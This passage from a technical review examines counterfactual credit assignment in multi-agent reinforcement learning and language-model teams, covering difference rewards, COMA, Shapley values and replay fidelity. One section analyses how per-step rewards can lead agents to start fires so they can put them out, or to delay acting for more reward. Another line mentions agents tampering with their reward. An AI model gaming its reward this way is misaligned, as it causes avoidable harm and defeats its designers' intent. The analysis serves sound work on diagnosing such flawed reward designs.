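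If the critics exaggerated all credit equally, training wouldn't suffer, because PPO rescales credit before using it. But there are signs that they also got the relative credit wrong. They ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as untrained critics did. They also assigned credit in many cases where none of the 20 actions changed the outcome in any replay. Even 256 replays per action left too much noise to tell whether the critics usually ranked an agent's actions correctly.

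These results come from one simulated task, and COMA did improve on the alternatives in StarCraft. Still, the results show that a high $R^2$ is not enough to conclude that a critic assigns credit correctly. Replaying a sample of decisions tests this more directly.

### Starting fires to put them out

FLARE's difference reward covers one step at a time, and adding up such rewards can encourage an agent to create problems that it can then solve. A made-up example, much simpler than FLARE, has two steps and starts with nothing burning. In the first step, an agent can light a fire, which burns one cell immediately. If nobody puts the fire out in the second step, it burns four more.

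The table compares three ways of rewarding the agent. The first counts only the burning it prevents at each step. The second is the full difference reward for each step, with doing nothing as the reference action. It also subtracts the burning the agent causes in that step. The third compares the whole episode with one in which the agent does nothing throughout.

| Behaviour | Cells burned | Burning prevented, step by step | Sum of step-by-step difference rewards | Whole-episode difference reward |
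|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light a fire, then put it out | 1 | +4 | −1 + 4 = +3 | −1 |
| Light a fire and leave it | 5 | 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −5 |

An agent trained on either of the step-by-step rewards would learn to light fires and put them out, although this burns a cell that would otherwise have been safe. The alignment proof fails because the reference is no longer fixed. The sum of step-by-step difference rewards is

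$$\sum_t \bigl[R(s_t, a_t) - R(s_t, c)\bigr]$$

and the second term depends on the state $s_t$, which the agent's earlier actions helped to create. By lighting a fire, the agent makes doing nothing in the next step look worse, and then gets credit for doing better than that. In the whole-episode comparison, the subtracted term is the return the team would have had if the agent had done nothing from the start. Nothing the agent does can change that number, so it cancels as before and the gain from lighting fires disappears.

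No action in FLARE can start a fire, but an agent could still earn more reward by waiting to put one out. Suppose a fire is already burning and would destroy one more cell in the first step and four in the second. Putting it out at once prevents one cell from burning in that step, for a reward of 1. Waiting a step loses that cell but earns 4. A difference reward calculated over the whole episode correctly favors acting at once, with 5 for acting and 4 for waiting. FLARE's teams trained with difference rewards still had the least burning despite this incentive, but it could matter more in other tasks. Moghaddasi suggests calculating the reward over several steps, which would also give firebreaks credit for the burning they prevent later.

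One can also replay a single decision to the end of the episode, as in the methods for language-model agents. If the agent lights a fire and its policy always puts fires out, lighting it gets a credit of −1 and putting it out gets +4. Each credit is correct for its own decision, but an algorithm that added the later +4 to the credit for lighting the fire would again reward the agent for lighting fires.

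Using the policy's average action as the reference for each step causes a different problem. The difference reward at any later step then averages zero by definition, whatever state the agent has created, so the average credit for an early action includes only its immediate effect. If the agent puts out half the fires it lights, each fire burns three cells on average, yet lighting one gets only 1 less credit than doing nothing.

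Castellini and colleagues add up difference rewards of this kind. Their proof that this leaves the average update unchanged is flawed, because an agent's action can affect the later terms that the method subtracts. The flaw may have mattered little in their landmark task, where agents were rewarded at every step for being close to the landmarks. COMA avoids both problems in principle, because its critic predicts the return to the end of the episode and each credit applies to only one action. In practice, how well it does so depends on the critic's accuracy.

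### Teams of language models

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to pairs of language models that solve mathematics problems in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the question alone. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's solo score. The Solver's reward instead combines the joint and solo scores, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to score.

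The researchers proved that subtracting the solo score leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, provided that the solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The update is less noisy than with the shared reward if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert g \rVert^2 (R_{\text{solo}} - b^*)^2\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert g \rVert^2 (b^*)^2\bigr], \qquad b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lVert g \rVert^2 R]}{\mathbb{E}[\lVert g \rVert^2]}$$

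Here $R$ is the joint score, $g$ is the direction that makes the Thinker's text more likely, and $b^*$ is the constant baseline that minimises the noise. On average, the solo score must be closer to $b^*$ than zero is.

Suppose scores are 0 or 1 and $g$ always has the same length, so $b^*$ is the pair's success rate on the question. If the solo attempt is independent and sometimes succeeds, the condition holds only when the pair succeeds at least half the time. With success rates of 80% for the pair and 70% for the Solver alone, the average squared credit falls from 0.80 to 0.38. With rates of 30% and 20%, it rises from 0.30 to 0.38.

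The theorem also compares CCPO with a shared reward that has no baseline, whereas GRPO already subtracts the average score of several attempts at the same question. In the 80% and 70% case, GRPO's subtraction leaves a variance of 0.16, and subtracting an independent solo score as well would raise it to 0.37. The solo and joint attempts share a question, but GRPO's average already accounts for its difficulty. In FLARE, by contrast, the two runs used the same random draws, so the subtraction removed their shared luck.

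The results were mixed. With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points on the MATH500 test for all four models. On AMC23, which has only 40 questions, it gained 10 to 15 points for three models and lost 12.5 for the fourth. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO that adjusts the probability of whole answers instead of single tokens, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with the shared reward. CCPO also used extra computation for the solo attempts, and the researchers did not give the shared-reward runs the same amount of computation.

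A medical study found that the shared reward worked better. Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, trained four agents to write reports on chest X-rays. Three described the left, right and central regions of the image, and a fourth combined their drafts into a final report. To measure a regional agent's contribution, the researchers removed its draft, had the fourth agent write the report again and subtracted the new score from the original one. The fourth agent kept the shared reward. The table gives the results on two collections of X-rays, where higher scores are better:

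| Measure | MIMIC-CXR, counterfactual reward | MIMIC-CXR, shared reward | IU X-ray, counterfactual reward | IU X-ray, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph (findings and how they relate) | 0.292 | 0.316 | 0.349 | 0.365 |
| CheXbert (presence of common conditions) | 0.518 | 0.556 | 0.478 | 0.516 |
| GREEN (a language model's rating of clinical accuracy) | 0.369 | 0.398 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

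Baba and colleagues suggest that removing a draft put the fourth agent in an unfamiliar situation, since it always receives all three in normal use. The difference in scores would then reflect both what the draft contributed and how well the agent copes without it.

The alignment proof implies that an unfamiliar reference should not by itself change which draft an agent prefers to write. Suppose the report scores 0.6 with a good draft, 0.5 with a poor one and 0.2 with none. The credits are 0.4 and 0.3, so the good draft keeps its lead of 0.1. Noise is a more likely source of harm, because if the fourth agent's reports vary a lot when a draft is missing, that variation directly affects the regional agent's credit. Replacing the draft with another one by the same agent, instead of deleting it, would keep the input familiar. It would also match COMA's reference, which is what the agent usually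 does.

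## Dividing credit with Shapley values

Removing one participant at a time gives misleading credit when contributions overlap. Suppose two agents search for the same fact, and the team earns 1 for finding it. If either agent would have found the fact alone, the team still earns 1 without the other, so both difference rewards are 0 and neither agent gets credit. If each agent instead finds half of the evidence and the team needs both halves, removing either agent loses the whole reward. Each agent then gets 1, and the credits add up to twice what the team earned.

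Contributions often overlap in teams of language models. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) found in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that removing an agent became a less reliable test of its contribution when later agents could reconstruct what it would have supplied.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a participant's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which participants could join. For agents A and B, there are two orders:

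| | Either agent is enough | The team needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first, then B | A adds 1, B adds 0 | A adds 0, B adds 1 |
| B joins first, then A | A adds 0, B adds 1 | A adds 1, B adds 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |
| Credit from removing one at a time | 0 each | 1 each |

For a set $N$ of $n$ participants, let $v(C)$ be the reward that a coalition $C$, meaning any group of them, would earn. The Shapley value of participant $i$ is

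$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $C$ join before $i$. Suppose a team needs one researcher and at least one of two writers. The researcher completes the team in four of the six possible orders and each writer does so in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Removing one participant at a time would give the researcher 1 and each writer 0.

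*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists the four conditions, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to what the full team earns, beyond what it would earn with nobody taking part.
- **Symmetry:** two participants who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
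- **Null player:** a participant who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if a task has two scores, the credit for their sum is the sum of the credits for each.

But a participant can affect the outcome and still get zero credit. Suppose the two robots at the narrow door jam instead of colliding when both go, and earn 0. Each robot adds 1 if it joins first and −1 if it joins second, so both Shapley values are 0.

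Some evidence suggests that averaging over coalitions identifies important parts better than testing parts one at a time. *SkillShapley* (2026) assigned credit to the steps in written instructions for language-model agents. Removing the steps with the highest Shapley values lowered performance faster than removing the steps that ranked highest when tested one at a time.

### Fair shares and bad incentives

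The Shapley value divides a reward fairly, but an agent that tries to increase its share can harm the team. Suppose either search agent is enough to earn the full reward of 1, and each one that works reduces the team's reward by 0.1. The team gets 0.9 with one agent working and 0.8 with both. The second agent's difference reward is −0.1, which correctly penalizes it for working. Its Shapley value is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × (−0.1) = 0.4, so training on that value would encourage it to keep working.

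The partner was present, but the 0.9 in this calculation is what the agent would have added without it. Symmetry gives duplicates equal shares of what they achieve. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves this for identical attempts at a problem and argues that removing one at a time undervalues them. However, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) write in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no Shapley credit.

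Whether Shapley values give updates that are correct on average depends on how the calculation treats absent agents. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) compare two rules in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. If the calculation deletes absent agents, only the comparison between the full team and the team without one agent is guaranteed to keep the average update correct. If absent agents instead take new actions drawn from their current policies, every comparison keeps it correct, and so does the Shapley average.

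In the example, suppose the partner always works and the other agent works half the time. Under the second rule, the partner still works even when counted as absent. The team earns 0.8 if the other agent works and 0.85 on average, so that agent's credit for working is −0.05.

All the signals that pass this test produce the same average update as the shared reward, so they can help only by reducing noise. Ben-Gal and Tong tested the simpler method of removing one agent at a time, in teams where a router picks one agent's answer to a mathematics problem. With nine agents, training was faster with this method than with the shared reward, and the method still worked at twice the learning rate. With three agents, there was no clear difference in training between the two.

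They also proved that one number per agent can account for the reward of every possible group only if the agents never interact. The first table shows why, since each agent gets ½ in both columns even though the team needs only one agent in the first case and both in the second.

### Actions as participants

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li and colleagues treat the actions in a single agent's episode as the participants. An agent always has to do something, so their method replaces actions instead of removing them. The replacements come from a reference policy, which supplies the reference action at each step. The method works as follows:

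1. Play an episode and record its states, actions, rewards and return.
2. Choose a random set of actions to replace.
3. Replay the episode from the beginning. At the chosen steps, the reference policy picks the action. At other steps, the agent repeats its original action if it is in the original state. If it is in a different state, its current policy picks a new action.
4. Reuse the recorded reward and next state wherever both the state and the action match the original. Otherwise, draw new ones.
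5. Subtract the replay's return from the original return.
6. Divide the difference among all the actions, and use these credits as the rewards for training.

Suppose the agent in their skill-and-luck problem picks each option half the time, and in one episode it took the skill branch, chose the right last action and earned 1. Replacing the first action keeps it on the skill branch half the time, for a return of 1, and otherwise puts it on the luck branch, where the average return is 0.5. This lowers the average return to 0.75, a loss of 0.25. Replacing only the last action loses 0.5, and so does replacing both.

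The first action's Shapley value is therefore ½ × 0.25 + ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.125. The last action's value is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.375. The two values sum to 0.5, the amount by which the episode's return exceeded the average.

With 100 actions, there are about $10^{30}$ possible sets to replace, so the method samples them. Each replay updates the credit of every action at once. If an episode has $T$ actions and replacing $k$ of them lowers the return by $f$, the estimated credit of action $t$ is

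$$\hat\phi_t = \frac{f}{q_k} \times \begin{cases} 1/k & \text{if the replay replaced it} \\ -1/(T-k) & \text{if the replay kept it} \end{cases}$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of choosing a set of size $k$. An action ends up with positive credit if the return tends to fall more when the replay replaces it than when the replay keeps it. The method mostly replaces either very few actions or nearly all of them, because that choice minimises the noise. *SAVOIR* (2026), which computes Shapley values for individual utterances in a conversation, also gives these extreme sizes more weight.

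A single replay gives only a very rough estimate of credit. If the return changes at all, even an irrelevant action gets a share of the difference, and its credit is zero only on average. Li and colleagues argue that their method reduces noise partly because irrelevant actions get exactly zero credit, but that result requires exact Shapley values. In two of their three training tasks, they used one replay per episode.

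### Why the best policy stays the same

Li and colleagues state a theorem that the new rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. By efficiency, the credits in an episode add up to the original return minus the return with every action replaced:

$$\sum_t \phi_t = Y - Y_{\text{ref}}$$

If the reference policy is fixed, the agent cannot change the average of $Y_{\text{ref}}$, so the policy with the highest average total credit is also the one with the highest average return. This is true even if the agent gets that return by tampering with its reward.

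The theorem needs two qualifications. First, Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the reference during training, so each policy is compared with itself and its average total credit is zero, whether the policy is good or bad. Second, the argument works only if the reference stays frozen while the algorithm computes an update.

The proof also concerns the total credit, whereas the method gives each action its own. It shows that crediting every action with the total would give the correct average update. In the example, the last action's advantage is 0.5 but its credit is 0.375. In general, when the reference is a frozen copy of the current policy, an action's average credit is its advantage multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is smaller when replacing earlier actions often takes the replay to a different state. Training still favours the better action in each state,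 but the updates are smaller in some states than in others.

Part of a second theorem is that any action that can affect the return gets non-zero credit. The proof fails to account for cases like the jammed robots, where positive and negative contributions cancel.

### Small tests with long delays

The researchers trained agents on small tasks with few enough states to list in a table. They compared φ-PPO, a version of PPO that uses the new credits, with ten other methods, including ordinary PPO, REINFORCE, HCA, CCA, COCOA and quantile credit assignment. φ-PPO also stores past episodes and trains more often on the parts where actions had large credits.

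SkillLuck extends the skill-and-luck problem to 100 steps, and the luck branch gives its random reward at the second step. Without added noise, several other methods matched or beat φ-PPO. The researchers then added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. This gave the return a standard deviation of about 29, while the skill branch yields at most 1. With this noise, φ-PPO did better than all the other methods, and both PPO and REINFORCE failed.

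In a similar task, only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise at each step had a standard deviation of 10. φ-PPO succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. φ-PPO needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but it replays each episode once, so it needed half as much simulation.

Combinatorial Lock tests how methods handle delayed rewards without noise. The agent must choose the correct action at every step to earn a reward of 1 at the end. At any point, it can instead take a shortcut that ends the episode for about half that reward. Each run began with one successful episode in memory, so it tested whether a method could learn from a known success.

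The researchers varied the length of the sequence from 5 to 25 steps. Only φ-PPO kept working beyond 10 steps, and all the rival methods had collapsed by 15. φ-PPO also failed when it trained on past episodes without favouring the important parts, and adding a memory of past episodes to PPO didn't help. φ-PPO got worse as the sequence grew, because almost any random replacement breaks a long sequence and most replays earn nothing.

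φ-PPO used 16 replays per episode in this task, or 17 times as many simulated steps as its rivals. It needed fewer episodes than they did, but it did not win on total simulation. The method also requires a simulator that can return to earlier states, and Li and colleagues leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

### The choice of reference policy

DoorKey shows how much the credit depends on the reference policy. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes at least 13 steps. Li and colleagues calculated the credits for one perfect episode with two reference policies, without training an agent on the task.

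When the reference acted at random, all 13 actions got nearly equal credit. A random agent is very unlikely to solve the task, so each correct step was necessary, like each half of the evidence in the search example. Credit fell somewhat after the door opened, because from there even a random agent sometimes reaches the goal.

The second reference walked the shortest route to the goal but ignored walls and never used the key. The steps after the door got almost no credit because this reference would have taken them anyway. The rest was split equally among picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the reference would not have made.

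Both sets of credits are correct, each for its own reference. The agent's own policy, which is the reference in training, would not be a useful reference here. If the agent always solves DoorKey the same way, its policy would replace each action with an identical one, so every credit would be zero.

### Luck in an action's own reward

Step 4 of the method redraws the luck at a step whenever the state or the action differs from the original. Li and colleagues assume that each combination of state and action has its own independent noise. They correctly point out that any environment can be written this way without changing its probabilities, but the counterfactual for a single episode depends on this choice, as it did when Alice's shot and pass had separate luck.

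Suppose Alice shoots and scores because the goalkeeper stumbled, and the recorded state doesn't include the stumble. She shoots half the time, so half of the replacement actions are also shots, which reuse the goal. The other half are passes, for which luck is resampled, and they score 60% of the time. The average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8, so the lucky shot gets a credit of +0.2, although its true counterfactual credit is 0. A missed shot gets −0.3, and the average over many shots is the correct −0.2.

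The problem is worse when the policy has many options. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0, whatever action it takes. If the agent had chosen its action with probability $p$, a win gives that action a credit of $(1-p) \times 0.5$. With two equally likely actions, the credit is 0.25, half of what the ordinary baseline would give. A language model rarely writes exactly the same text twice, so $p$ would be close to 0, the credit would be close to 0.5, and almost all the luck would remain.

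In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses 0 or 1 and earns that number, plus 100 if a fair coin lands heads. Li and colleagues say that choosing 1 always gets a credit of 1, which is true if the same coin toss applies to both choices. But their algorithm would toss the coin again when replacing 1 with 0, so the credit would be −99, 1 or 101. Its variance would be 5,000, twice the variance of the return.

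The method does remove luck at steps where the replay is in the original state and repeats the original action. This helps in SkillLuck, where the actions in between don't change what happens next. A language-model agent's state usually includes its whole transcript, so after one changed action the replay would never return to an original state. All later luck would be new, whereas in TWICE both branches share it.

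### Shapley credit in teams of language models

Yang and colleagues describe how to calculate true Shapley values for a team of language models. Their example has a planner, an agent that queries a database and an analyst. For each coalition, the system replays the original conversation until the first turn of an absent agent. From then on, the agents in the coalition write new messages, while the absent ones do nothing or follow a frozen reference model. The system then calculates each agent's credit from the scores of all eight coalitions. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

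Yang and colleagues' claim that the credits add up to the team's full score is true only if a team of reference agents would score zero. If such a team scored 0.3 and the real team scored 1, the credits would add up to 0.7.

The number of coalitions doubles with each extra agent, reaching 1,024 for ten agents. Most methods therefore approximate the Shapley value, some much more closely than others.

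#### SHARP

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduced SHARP, which trains one language model to act as both a planner and the workers that carry out its subtasks. Each role's reward combines three parts: whether the team's final answer was right, the role's own contribution, and whether its tool calls were valid.

The paper gives the full Shapley formula, but SHARP calculates a worker's contribution as

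$$R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

where $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the team's answer was right and $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the same episode with worker $m$ masked out. This is a difference reward, so it fails in both search examples. The planner's contribution is the average of its workers' credits, multiplied by a constant, with negative credits counted as zero. It therefore isn't a Shapley value either, and the planner pays no penalty in this part of the reward for a subtask that harms the answer.

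The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) says that SHARP uses Shapley sampling, but the formula samples no coalitions. Zhang more accurately calls this part of the reward "Shapley-style".

SHARP did improve results. The table compares it with a single agent and with MATPO, which trains a planner and workers on the shared reward alone. All three use the Qwen3-8B model:

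| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

The reward for valid tool calls may explain part of the difference from MATPO. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need several steps of reasoning, the score was 47.60 when only the planner received individual credit, 48.00 when only the workers did, and 50.76 when both did.

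During training, the share of workers with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. About 83% of workers still had zero credit afterward. The researchers suggest that much of these workers' output is redundant or neutral. Removing one worker at a time cannot distinguish a worker that found nothing from one that found a necessary fact that another worker also found. A true Shapley value would credit only the second, which matters to a developer deciding which workers to cut.

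#### Shapley-Coop

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to settle payments between self-interested language models. It prompts the models to consider how their actions affect others, propose payments, and divide the reward after the task, but it doesn't train them.

In the Escape Room game used to test Shapley-Coop, one agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever that lets the other leave through a door and earn 10. Neither can succeed alone, and together they earn 9. Each agent's Shapley value is therefore 4.5, so the agent that escapes should give 5.5 to the one that pulled the lever. Without negotiation, agents consistently failed to cooperate. Ordinary negotiation worked only occasionally, while the full Shapley-Coop procedure produced cooperation and splits close to the Shapley values.

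The 4.5 is a true Shapley value, but the general formula for longer tasks doesn't produce one. It averages an agent's contribution over all coalitions, but for every coalition it uses the full team's reward minus the reward without that agent. Averaging identical values changes nothing, so the result is again a difference reward. If neither agent could earn anything alone in Escape Room, this formula would credit each with 9, for a total of 18, which is twice the team's reward, and negotiation would have to resolve the conflict.

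In a harder game, four heroes fought a monster. Attacking earned a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks earned 0.5. Teams using the full procedure shared the protective work more evenly and performed better than teams with ordinary negotiation. A version without the final calculation under-rewarded the main protector by 4.5% and 6.3% at the first two difficulty levels, and the main healer by 3.7% at the third.

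Hua and colleagues also tested the system on two software projects with six roles each. They compared each role's share of the reward with a range based on its code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Seven of the 12 shares fell within their ranges. In the simpler project, the programmer and the chief technology officer each got 25%, but the programmer's range was 30.9% to 47.1% and the chief technology officer's was 5.0% to 11.7%. The comparison tests whether the shares look reasonable, but because it relies on counting outputs, it doesn't measure what the project would have lost without each role.

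#### Estimating coalitions without rerunning them

*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents HIS, a method for simulated robots and similar control tasks that does sample coalitions. HIS uses a learned critic to predict the reward each sampled coalition would get, instead of simulating it. This is closer to a Shapley value than SHARP's formula, but it depends on the critic's accuracy for teams that never acted.

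HIS also divides half of the reward equally and only the other half by Shapley value, to keep training stable when the estimates are poor. In a team of four that earns 1, an agent that does nothing still gets 0.125, which breaks the null-player condition. The paper's guarantees of a stable division assume that a participant adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one, which excludes cases where either of two agents could complete the task alone.

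Jiang and colleagues' method, SLIC, also avoids reruns. It starts from the parts of the final answer that earned points. A language model traces each part back through the conversation to the statements that support it and the agents that wrote them. SLIC then calculates Shapley values from these dependencies. In a three-agent medical task, it used 85.7% fewer model calls than rerunning every coalition and ranked the agents similarly (rank correlation 0.81). The researchers proved that the two calculations agree exactly under certain conditions, including that no agent's contribution hides another's.

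They also tested what happened when an agent made serious mistakes. In one workflow, several specialists worked in parallel and a final agent merged and formatted their results. The final agent added little content, so SLIC gave it very little credit. But when the researchers corrupted its work, the team's score fell sharply.

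## When credit can be identified from data

The test with the corrupted final agent showed that an experiment can reveal effects that a record of the conversation does not. Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data of the available kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. If an action's credit isn't identified, collecting more episodes of the same kind won't determine it. Zhang states two propositions about when credit is identified.

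### Comparing actions from a restored state

Zhang defines an action's credit as the average difference between two branches of an episode:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(a) - R(a') \mid z,\ a' \sim q,\ \rho\bigr]$$

Here $R(a)$ is the return after the action taken, $a$, and $a'$ is a reference action drawn from a distribution $q$. The state $z$ includes everything that precedes the decision and affects what follows. The protocol $\rho$ specifies which policy continues the episode, for how long, what scores the result and how the branches draw their random numbers.

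The first proposition covers experiments that restore $z$ before each branch. If both actions are possible at $z$ and both branches follow $\rho$, the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. Sharing random numbers between branches, as TWICE does, changes the estimate's variance but not its expected value.

The credit depends on the reference action, as with Alice's shot, and also on $\rho$. Suppose an agent fixes a bug 60% of the time if it reads the error log first and 50% of the time if it edits the code straight away. Reading the log then gets a credit of +0.10. If a stronger model took over after this step and always succeeded, the credit would be 0.

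Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, worked out when a written record is enough to restore the state of a team of language models. For any inserted message, the rest of the episode must have the same probabilities given the record as given the full state. This is true if the record contains everything the agents read, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. One can redraw a missing random value from its distribution given the record, which adds noise but no bias. The guarantee no longer applies if anything else that affects the outcome is missing.

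Their method, C3, returns to a point in the record, tries several alternative messages and lets the team finish after each. In a two-agent mathematics team, its ranking of the alternatives, based on four continuations each, correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 new continuations. Two such reference rankings correlated at 0.73 with each other. A critic trained on the same episodes reached 0.29, so learned credit was again less accurate than replay, as with the wildfire critics. The team scored 82.8% on MATH500 when trained with C3, and 74.5% when every message in an episode got the same credit.

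An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. In a ten-agent chain, alternatives for the opening message were ranked twice, each time using a different half of the continuations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.01, compared with 0.64 for the two-agent team. The correlation was so low because the alternatives for that first message differed very little in value.

### When a log leaves the sign of credit open

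Zhang's second proposition is that a log of text, actions and rewards may not even show whether an action helps or harms. In the proof, the action always copies a hidden coin, and the reward is always 1.

For example, suppose a shopping site randomly shows each visitor an old or a new checkout page. The agent presses button A on the old page and button B on the new one, and every purchase succeeds. The log stores the same text for both pages, so half its entries show A, half show B, and all show a reward of 1. At least two worlds fit this log:

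| Page (not in the log) | Button pressed | Reward | Other button in world 1 | Other button in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | A | 1 | B would earn 1 | B would earn 0 |
| New | B | 1 | A would earn 0 | A would earn 1 |

In world 1, button B works on both pages. Pressing B instead of A adds 0 on the old page and 1 on the new page, for an average effect of +½. In world 2, button A works on both pages, and the average effect of pressing B is −½. Both worlds produce the same log, so no calculation from the log can determine the sign of the effect.

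Zhang requires two conditions to estimate credit from logs without restoring the state. Exchangeability means that, among episodes with the same recorded history, the action chosen is independent of the reward each action would have earned. Positivity means that each action had some chance of being chosen in that situation.

The checkout log fails the first condition because the agent pressed B only on new pages. Recording the page version would fix this, but the log would then fail the second condition because the agent never pressed A on a new page. Recording fragility was enough to repair the engine log, because its operator had kept some engines of each kind and replaced others.

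Making the agent press buttons at random would settle the question without restoring anything. In world 1, B would always succeed and A would succeed half the time. Policy gradients on fresh episodes rely on this kind of random variation.

Positivity is especially hard to satisfy with language models, because one model rarely writes exactly what another would. The standard correction weights each logged episode by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the same actions. Gonuguntla (2026) explains in *The Replay Gap* that this correction struggles because, over 50 steps, the product of these ratios leaves few episodes with any real weight.

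Gonuguntla also tested a simpler way of using logs. The experiment switched an agent to a different model partway through software tasks, then compared the results with the second model's logged results from working alone. Predictions from these logs were correct 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every attempt failed. They missed all three successes that followed a switch and included two successes that didn't happen. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but always predicting failure would have been right in two of them.

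### Two coins with the same averages

Even a perfect randomised experiment may not identify the credit for a single episode. Suppose an agent chooses action 0 or 1, and the reward depends on a hidden fair coin toss. In one world, the reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever the agent does. In another, action 1 swaps these rewards. Both actions have an average reward of ½ in both worlds, so experiments that try one action per episode can't distinguish the two worlds.

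The counterfactuals differ in every episode. The table adds a third world, in which each action has its own coin:

| World | Credit after a reward of 1 | Credit after a reward of 0 | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin alone decides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The action reverses the coin | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Each action has its own coin | +½ | −½ | 0 |

The averages must agree because Buesing and colleagues proved that average counterfactual credit matches what experiments measure. The credit for one episode also depends on how the two outcomes are jointly distributed, which nobody observes. Li and colleagues' counterfactual Shapley method assumes independent noise, which amounts to choosing the third row.

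CCA would give zero credit in the second world, where the reward is statistically independent of the action even though the action affects it. CCA's check for leaks would therefore allow the reward into the hindsight summary, and the baseline would cancel it completely. The average update would still be correct, but the true credit in each episode is +1 or −1. Mesnard and colleagues' proof that CCA recovers counterfactual returns assumes that such coincidences don't occur.

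For an ordinary policy gradient, the choice between these worlds affects only the noise. It matters more to someone investigating a single failure, because the other action would also have failed in the first world but would have succeeded in the second. It also matters when a method treats positive and negative credit differently. Counting negative credits as zero, as SHARP does for its planner, would change the average credits to 0, ½ and ¼. Effects along particular causal paths raise a similar problem.

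A developer can distinguish the three worlds by saving the coins and rerunning the episode with a different action. This is possible in a simulator, but not with a customer who has already replied.

### What a replay restores

Replaying an agent's episode can mean re-entering its text, resuming the model's exact internal state or restoring the outside environment. Zhang asks researchers to say which of these they did.

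As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for the text so far. Re-entering the text recalculates them with slightly different rounding, because the order of the arithmetic depends partly on what else the hardware is processing. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how these rounding differences affect credit for single tokens in mathematics solutions. The main test used points where the model gave two tokens nearly equal probability, and ran four continuations after each.

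Matteson used credit calculated from the stored results as the reference. Re-entering the text changed whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 33.8% of the cases that could be compared. Repeating the calculation from the stored results changed it in 15.1%. Most of these changes were to or from zero. Credit switched between positive and negative in only 3.9% and 1.1% of cases, respectively.

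The errors from re-entering the text roughly averaged out, so they should do little harm to training that averages over many tokens. They matter more when researchers use credit to pick important tokens. Of the tokens picked by either re-entering the text or using the stored results, both methods picked 68%. Two runs that both used the stored results had an overlap of 84%. In a smaller test, software that always does the arithmetic in the same order removed every difference.

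Restoring an agent that uses tools also means restoring its files and programs. Gonuguntla did this by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container, which is an isolated software environment. In 707 of 708 cases, every command returned the same status code as in the original run. The code shows whether a command succeeded, but its output can differ even when the code is the same. Even with the environment restored and random sampling turned off, the smaller model departed from its original actions in more than 90% of replays.

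Some agent systems undo only file edits. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that a running program may then still have the undone edits in memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a way to copy an entire running container, including its programs, memory, files and internal network. Copying a chip-design session took about one second, compared with 86.5 seconds for saving and reloading it. The copies share memory until one of them changes it, so running several branches takes much less memory than running separate sessions.

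### Live websites and people

Copying a container doesn't restore anything outside it, so an email the agent has sent stays sent. Websites also change, services fail or limit requests, and people respond unpredictably. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that keeps its records of human contact and outside effects when it restores an earlier state.

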